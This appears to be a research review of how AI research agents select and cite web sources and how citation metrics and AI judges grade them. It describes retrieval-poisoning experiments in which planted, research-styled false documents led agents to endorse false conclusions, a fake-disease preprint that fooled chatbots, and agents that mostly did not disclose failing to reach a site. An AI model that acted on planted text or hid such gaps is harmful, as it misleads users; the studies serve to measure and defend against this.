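To measure what agents do next, Finder and colleagues compared 528 companies whose websites are easy for software to fetch and read with 528 whose websites are hard. They matched the two groups on web traffic, mentions by other sites and how much language models had already learned about the company. In 37,927 runs, they asked four agent programs, running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, about each company's prices, features and setup. Every question included the company's web address. The agents searched and read over several steps, as a research agent does, but wrote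 short answers for a buyer instead of long reports.

When a company's site was easy to read, 78% of the text of an average answer came from the company's own pages and 12% from search results. When the site was hard to read, those shares were 58% and 25%. Agents that hit a dead end still answered in about 99% of runs, using whatever else they had. In one run, the software company HashiCorp's site blocked an agent twice, and the agent ran seven web searches and ended up on the blogs of two competitors. Only 15.9% of the answers about hard-to-read companies disclosed that the agent had been unable to reach the company's site.

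Accuracy fell mostly because answers left out facts. The researchers compared runs in which the same agent program answered the same type of question about the same company, where one run used only the company's site and the other did not. Answers based only on the company's site got 48.3% of the requested facts right, against 34.3% for the others. Wrong facts rose only from 4% to 6%, but missing facts rose from 29% to 45%. An omission alone can mislead readers, as in the ten articles on the blood-pressure drug, which are misleading only because they leave out the dose.

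The researchers work for ora, a company that scores websites on how well agents can use them, and they used ora's own scores to divide the companies into groups. They did not change any website, so other differences between the companies could explain the results. For example, companies with hard-to-read sites may also publish less. The gain in accuracy disappeared for the two agent programs that read the most text per question, perhaps because they found the same facts elsewhere. Overall accuracy for the two groups was 51.7% and 49.8%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The study is therefore strong evidence that a site's readability is correlated with where an agent gets its material, but weaker evidence that the change in sources makes the answer worse.

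It did not test PDFs or paywalls, which matter more for the trial. A paywall typically leaves the abstract open, but the abstract may give the headline figure without the breakdown by dose. Software that converts a PDF to text can scramble a table, so that the 5% and the 12% no longer appear under the right doses. Automated readers seem to have trouble with PDFs in general, since many of CiteTrace's failed downloads were PDFs. A content farm earns money from visits, so it has no reason to put its pages behind a paywall.

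Blocking affects some agents more than others. Publishers can post instructions asking crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary, and Columbia Journalism Review found that several chatbots seemed to bypass them. An agent that follows the journal's instructions therefore can't read the trial, even though a less compliant agent might.

### Relevance and credibility

Once the agent has found both the trial and an article, it must decide how much weight to give each. A page is relevant if it addresses the question, and credible if there is good reason to believe it. An article headed "Does this drug cause dizziness?" is highly relevant, while the trial is mainly about blood pressure and covers the user's question in one row of a table. A model that chooses by relevance will pick the article. Confusing relevance with credibility can also lead a model to treat a joke as evidence. *New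 sources of inaccuracy* reports that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

Wan and colleagues tested in 2024 which of the two qualities moved the language models of the time. They collected web pages that disagreed on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave a model one excerpt for "yes" and one for "no". An excerpt's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave that excerpt's answer:

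win rate = pairings in which the model sided with the excerpt / all pairings of that excerpt with an opposing one

The researchers ran each pairing in both orders, since models can favour whichever text comes first. Then they edited the excerpts and measured the win rates again. The win rate rose substantially when they added a line saying that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or other features that people take as signs of reliability made no difference or lowered it.

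The test is now dated, because it used GPT-4, Claude Instant, LLaMA-2 and two others of that generation. It also removed much of what a person would use to judge credibility. The excerpts came without web addresses or dates, and the researchers told the models to use only the information in the text. A model could hardly favor a medical journal over a content farm without being told which excerpt came from which.

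In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues put the names back and tested real research agents. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it. They varied the standing of the institution behind each document and presented the documents as research papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. They then added the documents to the material the agents could retrieve, without publishing anything on the web. The agents were two open-source programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. An AI judge counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. The judge agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

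None of the open-source agents' reports reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7% did when there was one. The next table gives the rates with three planted documents. The institution rows all use documents styled as research papers, and the style rows all use high-standing institutions, so "high standing" and "research paper" are the same test.

| Planted documents | DeerFlow and WebThinker | Gemini Deep Research |
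|---|---|---|
| Institution of high standing | 61.0% | 54% |
| Institution of medium standing | 57.7% | 46% |
| Institution of low standing | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

So these agents did respond to signs of credibility, which should make them more likely to choose the trial over the ten articles. But a writer can fake those signs. Every planted paper was false, yet its format made it more persuasive than a news article making the same false claim. An article on the drug could gain the same advantage with an impressive institute's name and a section headed "Methods". Oddly, blogs also persuaded the agents more often than news articles did. If that holds on the open web, it would help both the expert's personal blog and the content farm's blog.

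Wan and colleagues made small edits to anonymous excerpts, while Zhu and colleagues changed the whole genre and put an institution's name on it, so the result does not show that models' response to style changed between 2024 and 2026. *Beyond Keywords* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, in a simulation scored by an AI model, rewording a page could increase its influence on the answer.

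The format of a paper has also misled chat models outside the laboratory. In 2024 Swedish researchers uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin disease, "bixonimania", to a preprint server. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The fake studies referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, which would have alerted almost any human reader.

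Position in the search results hardly mattered in the July 2026 test. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the planted documents came first in the list and in 64.5% when they came last. This may still be consistent with the complaint of Anthropic's testers about low-ranking sources, because rank may matter mostly by determining which pages make the list. Every planted document was already on it, and the agents retrieved only ten results per query by default. The planted documents also offered a striking conclusion that no other page had, which gave an agent a reason to pick them wherever they appeared. When ten articles all answer the same question, an agent has no such reason to read to the end of the list.

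Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents entered before the research began, and in 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later searches can challenge or displace an early mistake. An agent that reads one of the ten articles at the start may still come across the trial, but one that finds it while filling a last gap in the report probably won't look further.

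The researchers made sure that each agent could retrieve documents written to mislead on exactly its task, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents go wrong on the open web, where a content farm's page is more often thin than false. The researchers could not alter Gemini's web search, so they gave it the documents as local files. An agent may reasonably trust a file from its user more than a page from a stranger, which makes it more notable that Gemini still rejected most documents from institutions of low standing.

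### Recognising a weak page and avoiding it

An agent might choose a weak page because it cannot tell that the page is weak. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RAGCap-Bench*. They turned search results from research agents' working records into multiple-choice questions and asked models to pick out the less credible sources. Three specialists in language technology supplied the correct answers.

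Models scored between 10% and 40% on exact match, which requires a model to pick every unreliable source and no others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 35%. They scored 84% and 83% on a measure that gives partial credit, so their answers were usually close but misjudged at least one source. From the models' reasoning, the researchers found that models often accepted a page because it was informative, even when its origin was questionable.

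GPT-4o was among the worst models at identifying unreliable sources, at 10%. But when the researchers gave it search results that contained little or nothing useful, it correctly declined to answer 97.3% of the time, more often than any other model. This illustrates how a model can be excellent at recognizing when pages don't answer a question and still be poor at recognizing when they aren't credible.

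The test seems to have only 20 questions on source credibility, because all the exact-match scores fit that number. A score of 35% would then be seven right answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The researchers also removed questions on which all their trial models gave the same answer, which made the test harder than an ordinary page of search results. The scores are good evidence that models make mistakes on hard cases, but they aren't precise enough to rank the models.

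Getting better at recognizing misleading documents would not necessarily stop agents from relying on them. Zhu and colleagues kept a planted document only if five models, each with a search tool, had all judged it misleading. Three of those models later ran DeerFlow and WebThinker. The same model could therefore identify a document as misleading when asked to judge it, yet still base a report on its conclusion when not asked. The researchers revised or discarded every document that fooled a model, so the selection guaranteed a perfect recognition score. But it also makes the later failure more informative, because the models had already shown that they could recognize these documents as misleading.

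Wan and colleagues found a similar gap in older models. A model's rating of how convincing an excerpt was had little to do with whether the excerpt swayed its answer. Models also don't always answer direct questions consistently. Tangermann reports that in 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania "probably a made-up" label, then said a few days later that the disease was real.

One reasonable explanation for the gap is that a model judging a single document can concentrate on checking its claims and search for confirmation. A research agent has to read dozens of pages and finish a report, and it may not have been instructed to doubt any of them. A model that can recognise a false page when asked may therefore still use one when nobody asks it to check. It is less certain whether the same holds for pages that are merely second-hand. A good test would give one model the trial and the ten articles twice,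 once with a request to rate them and once with only the user's question.

### From subagent to final report

Even if a subagent finds the trial and reads the table correctly, the 5% still has to reach the user through other agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for finding where in such a chain a citation goes wrong. They applied it to three open-source research agents: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, a searcher condenses the search results, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator (a lead agent) assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which writes the chapters.

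The method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that this agent received, instead of with the original web pages. An AI judge works through up to three checks:

1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that came without citations and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. If not, the agent relied on uncited material.
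3. It checks whether the sentence carries the citations that belong to those passages. If not, the agent dropped some or all of them.

The method traces an error in a finished report backward, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's sentence passes all the checks, the method moves to the agent that supplied the passage, and continues back until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q, so the results are reliable enough to show large differences but not small ones.

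The share of sampled output with a mistake depended heavily on the agent's job:

| Agent and task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracting snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, writing summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher is the exception among the searchers because it summarizes all the documents from a query together. In the dizziness example, a summary of the trial alone would probably report each dose with its own rate. A summary of the trial together with several articles might well report "5–12% of patients" and cite all of them, which hides both the dose and the disagreement. Model capability may also matter, since AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker models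 for their searchers and researchers than for their orchestrators.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in finished reports came from the orchestrator, compared with 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's role, because the method works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher garbled a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake. In other cases the orchestrator did nothing wrong. Hirsch and colleagues describe one in which a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on faithfully.

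Tests of two changes to AI-Q give some evidence about causes. The first change replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages the notes cited. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, as one would expect if the notes were making the citations worse. The second added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and both measures rose by about the same amount or somewhat less. But each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a five-point gain on 50 questions could be partly luck.

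All of this concerns citation support. The method treats whatever an agent receives as correct, so it counts no mistake when a subagent copies "12% of patients" from a content farm and links to the page properly. The method does not measure how often an agent picks the wrong kind of source or fails to warn the next agent about it. If agents lose citations and invent details when they pass on notes, they probably also lose warnings such as "this figure comes from an unsigned article", but that is an inference.

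The system can lose the trial at one last stage, when it attaches citations. Sometimes this step malfunctions, as when MS-Agent's final reports cited the reporter's internal notes instead of a web page. But even a citation step that works as intended can select the weak source. Anthropic's citation agent, for example, is allowed to link only to a document that directly supports the finished sentence. If the lead agent has written that the drug makes 12% of patients dizzy, all ten articles fully support the sentence, but the trial does not, because its 12% applies only to the double dose. A citation agent that followed its instructions would link to an article and leave out the trial, even if a subagent had read it.

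## Why citation checks cannot see a weak source

A report that gives the misleading 12% dizziness rate and links to one of the ten articles passes an automated citation check of the kind most benchmarks for research agents use. The check misses weak sources because of how it works, so the main argument here is logical. The relevant experiments used research agents, except for an early audit of AI search engines.

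### How the check works

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two standard measures while auditing four AI search engines. They relied on 34 human annotators, but the procedure is much the same when software does the work:

1. Split the answer into claims and note which citations belong to each.
2. Fetch each cited page.
3. Decide whether the page supports the claim.
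4. Count the results.

The counts give two scores:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims about the outside world

Each score makes up for a weakness in the other. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

Liu, Zhang and Liang also count citations that each support only part of a sentence, as long as the citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites one page confirming each claim, both citations count as supporting.

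Their annotators counted a claim as supported if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to the cited pages, ..." with the claim at the end. A listener can accept that sentence without believing the pages. For example, "According to this content farm, 12% of patients get dizzy" is true if the content farm published that figure, even if the figure is wrong.

Human annotation is slow, so researchers automated it. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes how the ALCE benchmark used a model for the third step, to decide whether one text follows from another. Later researchers proposed using general language models as judges instead, but these still compared a claim with a cited text.

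Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, built a version for research agents, with 100 tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. They call the citation part FACT, short for "Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness". An AI judge extracts each statement together with the web address it cites, and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same address. Software then downloads the page's text, and the judge answers "support" or "not support". FACT reports two numbers:

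citation accuracy = the average, over all tasks, of (supported pairs / all pairs)

effective citations = supported pairs in all reports / number of tasks

Citation accuracy is citation precision, calculated for each report and then averaged. Effective citations is a count, not a form of recall, because claims without a citation never enter the calculation. Of the four research agents tested in spring 2025, Perplexity's had the highest accuracy, at 90.2%, and about 31 effective citations per report. Google's Gemini agent had 81.4% accuracy and about 111 effective citations per report. Neither metric measures whether the cited pages were clinical trials or content farms.

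FACT's judge is good at its own task. In a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with people on 96% of those they had marked as supported and 92% of those they had marked as unsupported. Yu and colleagues still used both measures in 2026.

### Swapping every source

For a report with *N* citations, where claim *cᵢ* cites a page with text *pᵢ*, precision comes down to

precision = (1/*N*) × Σ support(*cᵢ*, *pᵢ*)

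where "support" is 1 if the text backs the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The formula has no term for who published the page, when, or how the writer knew.

A report might make 25 claims, 20 of which have one citation each. If 18 of those citations support their claims, precision is 18/20 = 0.90 and recall is 18/25 = 0.72. Replacing all 20 sources with content-farm pages that repeat the relevant passages would change neither score, because the same 18 citations would still support their claims and the other two still wouldn't. FACT would give 90% accuracy and 18 effective citations both times.

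A capable judge might detect a page's adverts and missing byline. But its task is to assess whether the page supports the claim, so marking the citation down for any other reason would be an error under the benchmark's definition.

The closest published experiment changes the claims as well as the sources. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a correct version and a plausible false one, and gave every version a matching citation. They then replaced a growing share of the true claims with the false ones. FACT's score stayed flat, even when every claim in the report was false. This result was guaranteed because every citation matched its claim, but it illustrates how little the score depends on whether the source is right. The researchers call the mistake of trusting the score the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy".

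The paper's own factuality score, based on a web search for evidence for and against each claim, fell steadily as the number of false claims increased. The score would help check the 12% figure if the search found the trial. It would not expose a content farm that had copied a correct figure, because the claim would be true.

### How a worse source can score higher

Replacing a good source with a poor one can even improve the score. Suppose the two failed citations in the example link to clinical trials. They fail because the agent simplified the trials' results in the same way the ten articles do. If the agent cites articles with the simplified figures for both sentences instead, precision rises from 0.90 to 1.00 and recall from 0.72 to 0.80. The report still misleads its reader, and the trials are now harder to find.

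Copying has a similar effect. In the 2023 audit, the search engines with higher citation precision tended to give answers people found less useful (correlation −0.96, though from only four systems). Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which makes it easy for a citation to support the answer. If so, an article with a ready-made sentence has an advantage over a trial, because an agent has to turn the trial's table into a sentence and can make a mistake.

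Some versions of the check also favour pages that gather facts from elsewhere. FACT judges each citation separately, so if a sentence compares dizziness rates for two drugs and cites a trial of each, a strict judge would fail both citations because neither trial supports the whole comparison. A single article that collected both rates would pass. The 2023 audit avoids this problem because its rule for partial support counts the two trials together.

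*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) presents DualGraph, a research agent that scored 57.6% on FACT's citation accuracy when it ran on GPT-5. When the researchers sampled 20 cases and had all the citations for each claim judged together, accuracy was 90.5%. The researchers had an interest in explaining their own system's low score, and the sample is small, but a 33-point gap is unlikely to be all noise.

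Counting citations also rewards repetition. FACT merges duplicate facts only when they cite the same address, so an agent that attaches all ten articles to the dizziness claim gets ten effective citations, while an agent that cites only the trial, for a figure the trial supports, gets one. *A Tale of Two Graphs* warns about this inflation and gives the example of posts on Baidu's Baijiahao platform, which often reproduce material from better sites. It adds that some agents score low on effective citations because they filter out duplicated or less credible pages.

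*DeepTRACE* (2025), another audit of research agents, has a measure with the same tendency:

citation thoroughness = accurate citations in the answer / all accurate citations it could have made

If eleven of an answer's sources support a sentence and the agent cites only the best one, the thoroughness score for that sentence is 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent would have to cite all eleven to get a full score.

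### Working links and relevant pages

A link that opens on the right subject looks reassuring. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested how much that reassurance is worth. They ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions and put every citation through three yes-or-no checks:

- **Link Works:** the address returns a readable page.
- **Relevant Content:** the page is about the same topic as the claim.
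- **Fact Check:** the page supports the claim's specific facts.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant. Only 39% to 77% of citations passed the Fact Check, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. The other three models, all open-source, produced a cited report in at most 40% of attempts.

The researchers then varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page reads, two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations that passed the Fact Check:

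| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's abstract describes this as an average drop of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Claude Opus lost 22, so the average doesn't describe either model well. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. A score of 78.6% could come from just 11 out of 14, so the steep drops at the two ends of GPT-5.4's column may be partly due to chance. Both models still got worse overall as the limit rose, while the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%.

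This is good evidence that the first two checks are poor substitutes for the third. Onweller and colleagues also attribute the decline to how the models combine facts "rather than source selection". By source selection they mean finding pages that open and are on topic. A content farm does very well on both checks, while a paywalled medical journal can fail the first. The figure could therefore have stayed at 92% whether the sources got better, got worse or stayed the same as the agents searched more.

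The Fact Check tests whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true claim fails if its link goes to the wrong page, and a false figure copied from a content farm passes. It doesn't measure source quality, or accuracy in the usual sense, so the table doesn't show that agents should search less. An agent that makes 150 tool calls might find the trial itself but misread its results, and so score lower than one that makes two calls and copies the first article it finds, despite using a better source. The researchers did not record what kinds of page the agents cited, so their data can't distinguish this from a real decline in both source quality and accuracy.

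Two features of the method may also have lowered the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including the model's own commentary. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. The paper does not specify whether the Fact Check had the same limit. If it did, a figure in a table halfway through a trial report would have counted as missing, while an article with the figure in its opening paragraph would have passed.

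### What the benchmarks measure

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, list the metrics of 17 benchmarks that grade scientific or research reports. Counting their entries gives this picture:

| Metric | What it measures | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | Share of citations that support their claims | 13 |
| Citation recall | Share of claims that their citations support | 11 or 12 |
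| General rubric | Content, organisation, attribution and similar qualities | 7 |
| Fact check | Agreement with a set of known facts | 6 |
| Content rubric | Coverage of the points a good answer needs | 4 |
| Answer quality | Other qualities of the answer | 3 |
| Answer relevance | Share of the report that addresses the question | 1 |

*ResearcherBench* (2025) is the uncertain entry, since one version of the list includes it with citation recall and another includes it without. Its "groundedness" score measures how much of a report has citations.

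Fourteen of the 17 benchmarks use citation precision, citation recall or both, and none has a separate metric for source quality. Fourteen is probably an undercount. The list puts DeepResearch-ReportEval under fact checking and answer quality, but *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), which introduced it, describes a judge that compares each claim with its cited source and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none.

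These categories are broad, so some benchmarks may assess source quality without a separate metric for it. A general rubric can include a line about sources, as Anthropic's did. Two of the benchmarks, OpenScholar and ScholarQA-CS2, also work from an index of academic papers, which should keep out content farms. A separate source score matters more when an agent can cite anything on the open web.

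The names of these metrics could easily lead a reader who sees a high score to assume that somebody had assessed the publishers, which the metrics don't do. FACT has "trustworthiness" in its name, and *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which reuses FACT on harder prompts, describes the result as a test of "evidence trustworthiness". Ben Avraham and colleagues grouped the criteria of four benchmarks and called one group "Source Quality", but they define it as citation support plus factual correctness.

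DREAM, which is not among the 17, adds a score for the publisher. An AI judge rates each cited website from 1 to 10 for reputation and reliability, and DREAM's description lists "clickbait farms" as sites to penalise even when their content matches the claim. This score is separate from citation support because an unreliable site can still fully support a claim. CiteTrace's results for chat models are consistent with this, with almost one citation in five failing on suitability alone.

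### What citation checks are good for

The best argument for citation checks is that they catch a different and very common fault, which is citing a source that doesn't support the claim. In the 2023 audit, 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, and citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Three years later, Onweller and colleagues still found that between a quarter and three-fifths of the leading models' citations failed the Fact Check. Their method may have exaggerated some of those failures, but many readers will still click a link and not find what the report attributes to it.

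Judging the source alone would miss these errors. Hirsch and colleagues describe a research agent that claimed PwC's billion-dollar investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The percentage was not in the source it cited. The agent had taken it from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article but cited neither. A reviewer who looked only at the publisher of the cited page would have no reason to object, but a citation check flags the sentence. In another case, an agent took a claim from notes that cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation, so the reader lost a primary source the agent had already found.

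Some research agents have more basic problems than weak sources. Ben Avraham and colleagues combined the share of claims with a citation and the share of cited claims that their sources supported into a single score out of 100. The open-source agent Smolagents scored 4.8, mainly because it rarely cited anything. LangChain's agent cited more often and scored 15.9, but its sources frequently failed to support its claims. Agents like these would gain little from higher-quality sources until they reliably cite sources that support their claims.

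Citation support is also easier to judge consistently than source quality. Two people need only the claim and the cited page to settle whether the page supports the claim. To decide whether the page is credible, they need to know who wrote it, where its facts came from and what better evidence exists, and they may reasonably disagree.

Liu, Zhang and Liang described verifiability as a prerequisite for a trustworthy search engine, since it lets readers check claims for themselves. They never presented their measures as a rating of sources. The measures become misleading when a developer uses them to choose between two versions of an agent. If a change made the agent cite articles about trials instead of the trials themselves, citation precision could stay the same or rise, and the good score would give the developer a reason to keep the change.

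## Why rubric-based AI judges pass reports built on weak sources

Unlike a citation check, a rubric can include a criterion for source quality. Anthropic's rubric had one, but it still took human testers to notice the content farms. The experiments in this section tested AI judges on the work of research agents, or on text written to resemble it, so they are closer to Anthropic's situation than the studies of chat models. None of them planted a weak source to see whether a judge would flag it, but they do show how often judges miss other errors. The rest of the explanation is reasoning from what a judge receives and how developers combine its scores.

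### From criteria to a score

For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a separate rubric for each of 101 research questions. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second reviewed the draft until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. The rubrics have 2,593 criteria, about 26 per question.

Each criterion has a weight between −5 and +5. Positive weights reward something a good report should contain, and negative weights penalise faults such as a factual error. An AI judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the score is

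score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has 26 criteria, each with a weight of 3. A report that fails one and satisfies the rest scores 75/78, or 96%. Sharma and colleagues use weights of 4 and 5 for criteria they call mandatory, meaning that a report that fails one is fundamentally flawed. But the formula doesn't automatically fail such a report. If the failed criterion had a weight of 5, the report would still score 75/80, or 94%.

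One of the six categories of criteria is "Use of References". It covers whether a report has citations where a reader would expect them, whether those citations are specific, relevant and appropriate, and whether they support the claims. In the published example, a summary of research on language models should cite the key papers. This tests source selection, because an agent that cited only articles about those papers would fail. But the person writing the criterion has to know which sources matter. The rubric writers had strong backgrounds in science and technology and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each question.

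Sharma and colleagues tested three agents, from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, and found that they failed on references much less often than on unstated requirements or on combining information. Google's agent scored highest overall, at 67.7%. Sharma and colleagues say that agents handle the "relevance and authority" of sources badly, but the figures they give for this are DeepResearch Bench's citation counts and citation accuracy, neither of which measures authority.

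### How an average hides a low score

As an illustration, and not as Anthropic's formula, which is unknown, suppose that a report receives these scores on Anthropic's five criteria and the pass mark is 0.75:

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.95 |
| Citation accuracy | 0.95 |
| Completeness | 0.90 |
| Tool efficiency | 0.90 |
| Source quality | 0.30 |

(0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30) / 5 = 4.00 / 5 = 0.80

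The judge correctly gives the sources a low score, 0.30, but the report still passes because the five scores are averaged. The other four add up to 3.70 and a pass takes a total of 3.75, so the report would pass with any source score of 0.05 or higher.

A developer can avoid this by giving each criterion its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 for source quality, the report in the illustration would fail. *A Tale of Two Graphs* describes a similar rule in the DualGraph agent, which stops searching only when each of six scores for its outline is high enough, including one for the quality of the evidence and citations.

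*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, shows how far dilution can go. It sets 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. One judge, GPT-5.2, scores each report on 101 rubric items, which produce five scores for the quality of the writing and analysis. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, reads the cited pages and produces the data for two scores on the quality and quantity of the information. The overall result is the average of all seven scores, on a scale of 0 to 10.

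DEER does rate sources. As GPT-5-mini checks whether a page supports the report's claims, it also labels the page as reliable or unreliable, and DEER calculates

reference reliability = references that are reliable and support the content / references used

This metric shares a subcategory with one that records whether the page opened. That subcategory is one of five in the information integrity score, which is one of seven main scores. If DEER's averaging follows that structure, reliability makes up 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/7 = 1/70 of the overall result. Replacing every reliable source in a report with an unreliable one that supports the same claims would then lower the overall score by 0.14 points out of 10. Even if the six integrity metrics counted equally, the drop would be only 0.24. The 16 systems in the main test scored between 4.88 and 6.62, so a drop of that size could change the order of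 two systems with close scores but would not turn a good result into a bad one.

Two of DEER's other metrics would actually reward an agent for citing the ten copied articles about dizziness. One counts the references that support a claim and gives full marks for 37 or more, whoever published them. The other measures how evenly a report spreads its citations over its references:

diversity = 10 × (1 − (*H* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*))

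Here *N* is the number of references, and *H* is the sum of the squares of each reference's share of the citations. If a report cites each of the ten articles once, *H* is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which equals 1/*N*, so the diversity score is a perfect 10. The formula does not account for the fact that all ten articles took their figure from the same place.

DEER's results also show that a report can read well without any sources. GPT-5.2 with no web search had the highest average on the five writing and analysis scores, at 6.99, compared with 6.33 for OpenAI's Deep Research. But it scored 2.11 for information integrity, while Deep Research scored 6.97. A developer who looked only at the writing and analysis scores would choose the model without web search.

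### What the judge can know about a source

Averaging matters only if the judge gives weak sources a low score. The first reason to doubt that it will is that it can't compare the agent's sources with the pages the agent passed over. In the ResearchRubrics formula, the judge receives the question, the report and one criterion. DEER's second judge also receives text from the cited pages. Neither receives the agent's search results. A judge given ten health articles about dizziness might guess that a clinical trial exists, since new drugs normally have trials, but if the question were about an obscure piece of software, it could hardly guess that the designer had explained the answer in a blog post that ranked ninth in the search results.

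Without the alternatives, a judge has to rate each source on its own, and the site's name and type are the easiest things to go by. DEER's prompt encourages this by giving official statistics, academic journals and authoritative institutions as examples of reliable sources, and personal blogs and social media posts as examples of unreliable ones. The software designer's blog would probably count as unreliable. A content farm with a medical-sounding name fits neither set of examples, so the judge has to decide for itself. The label also applies to the whole web address, regardless of the question.

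We don't know how often DEER's reliability label is right. Two people checked a sample of 100 claims and agreed well on whether the cited page supported each one, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but Han and colleagues give no such figure for reliability.

The judge may also favor the same kinds of pages as the agent, since both are language models and sometimes the same model. If an agent favors pages that are informative or formatted like research papers, the judge may too. This is plausible, but none of the studies here tested it directly. That would require one model to choose sources and then grade them, with human ratings for comparison.

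### Errors planted on purpose

Comparing a judge's overall scores with people's scores shows whether the two prefer the same reports, but not which faults the judge misses. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) used a stricter method. A language model inserted one error into each of a set of trajectories and reports from research agents, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators then confirmed that only the altered version contained the error and that the edit had caused no other major problem. The originals may have had flaws of their own, but these were in both versions.

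The finished set had 472 pairs. In 140 the error was in the agent's reasoning, in 132 it was in the agent's use of tools such as search, and in 200 it was in the final report. Fourteen models acted as judges. Each scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table has half of the judges, including the best in each column:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
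|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4% | **54.5%** | **47.5%** |
| GPT-OSS-120B | **45.7%** | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

It would be easy to read 47.5% as slightly worse than tossing a coin. But a tie counts as a miss, so 50% is not the chance level. A judge that gave every report 4 out of 5 would score 0%. A judge that couldn't see the errors, but whose scores varied at random, would tie on some share *t* of the pairs and get half of the others right:

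accuracy of a blind judge = (1 − *t*) / 2

If such a judge tied on 60% of the pairs, it would score 20%. The same rule makes the real scores ambiguous. GPT-5.3-codex would have the same accuracy whether it tied on 52.5% of the report pairs and never preferred the faulty version, or tied rarely and often preferred the faulty version.

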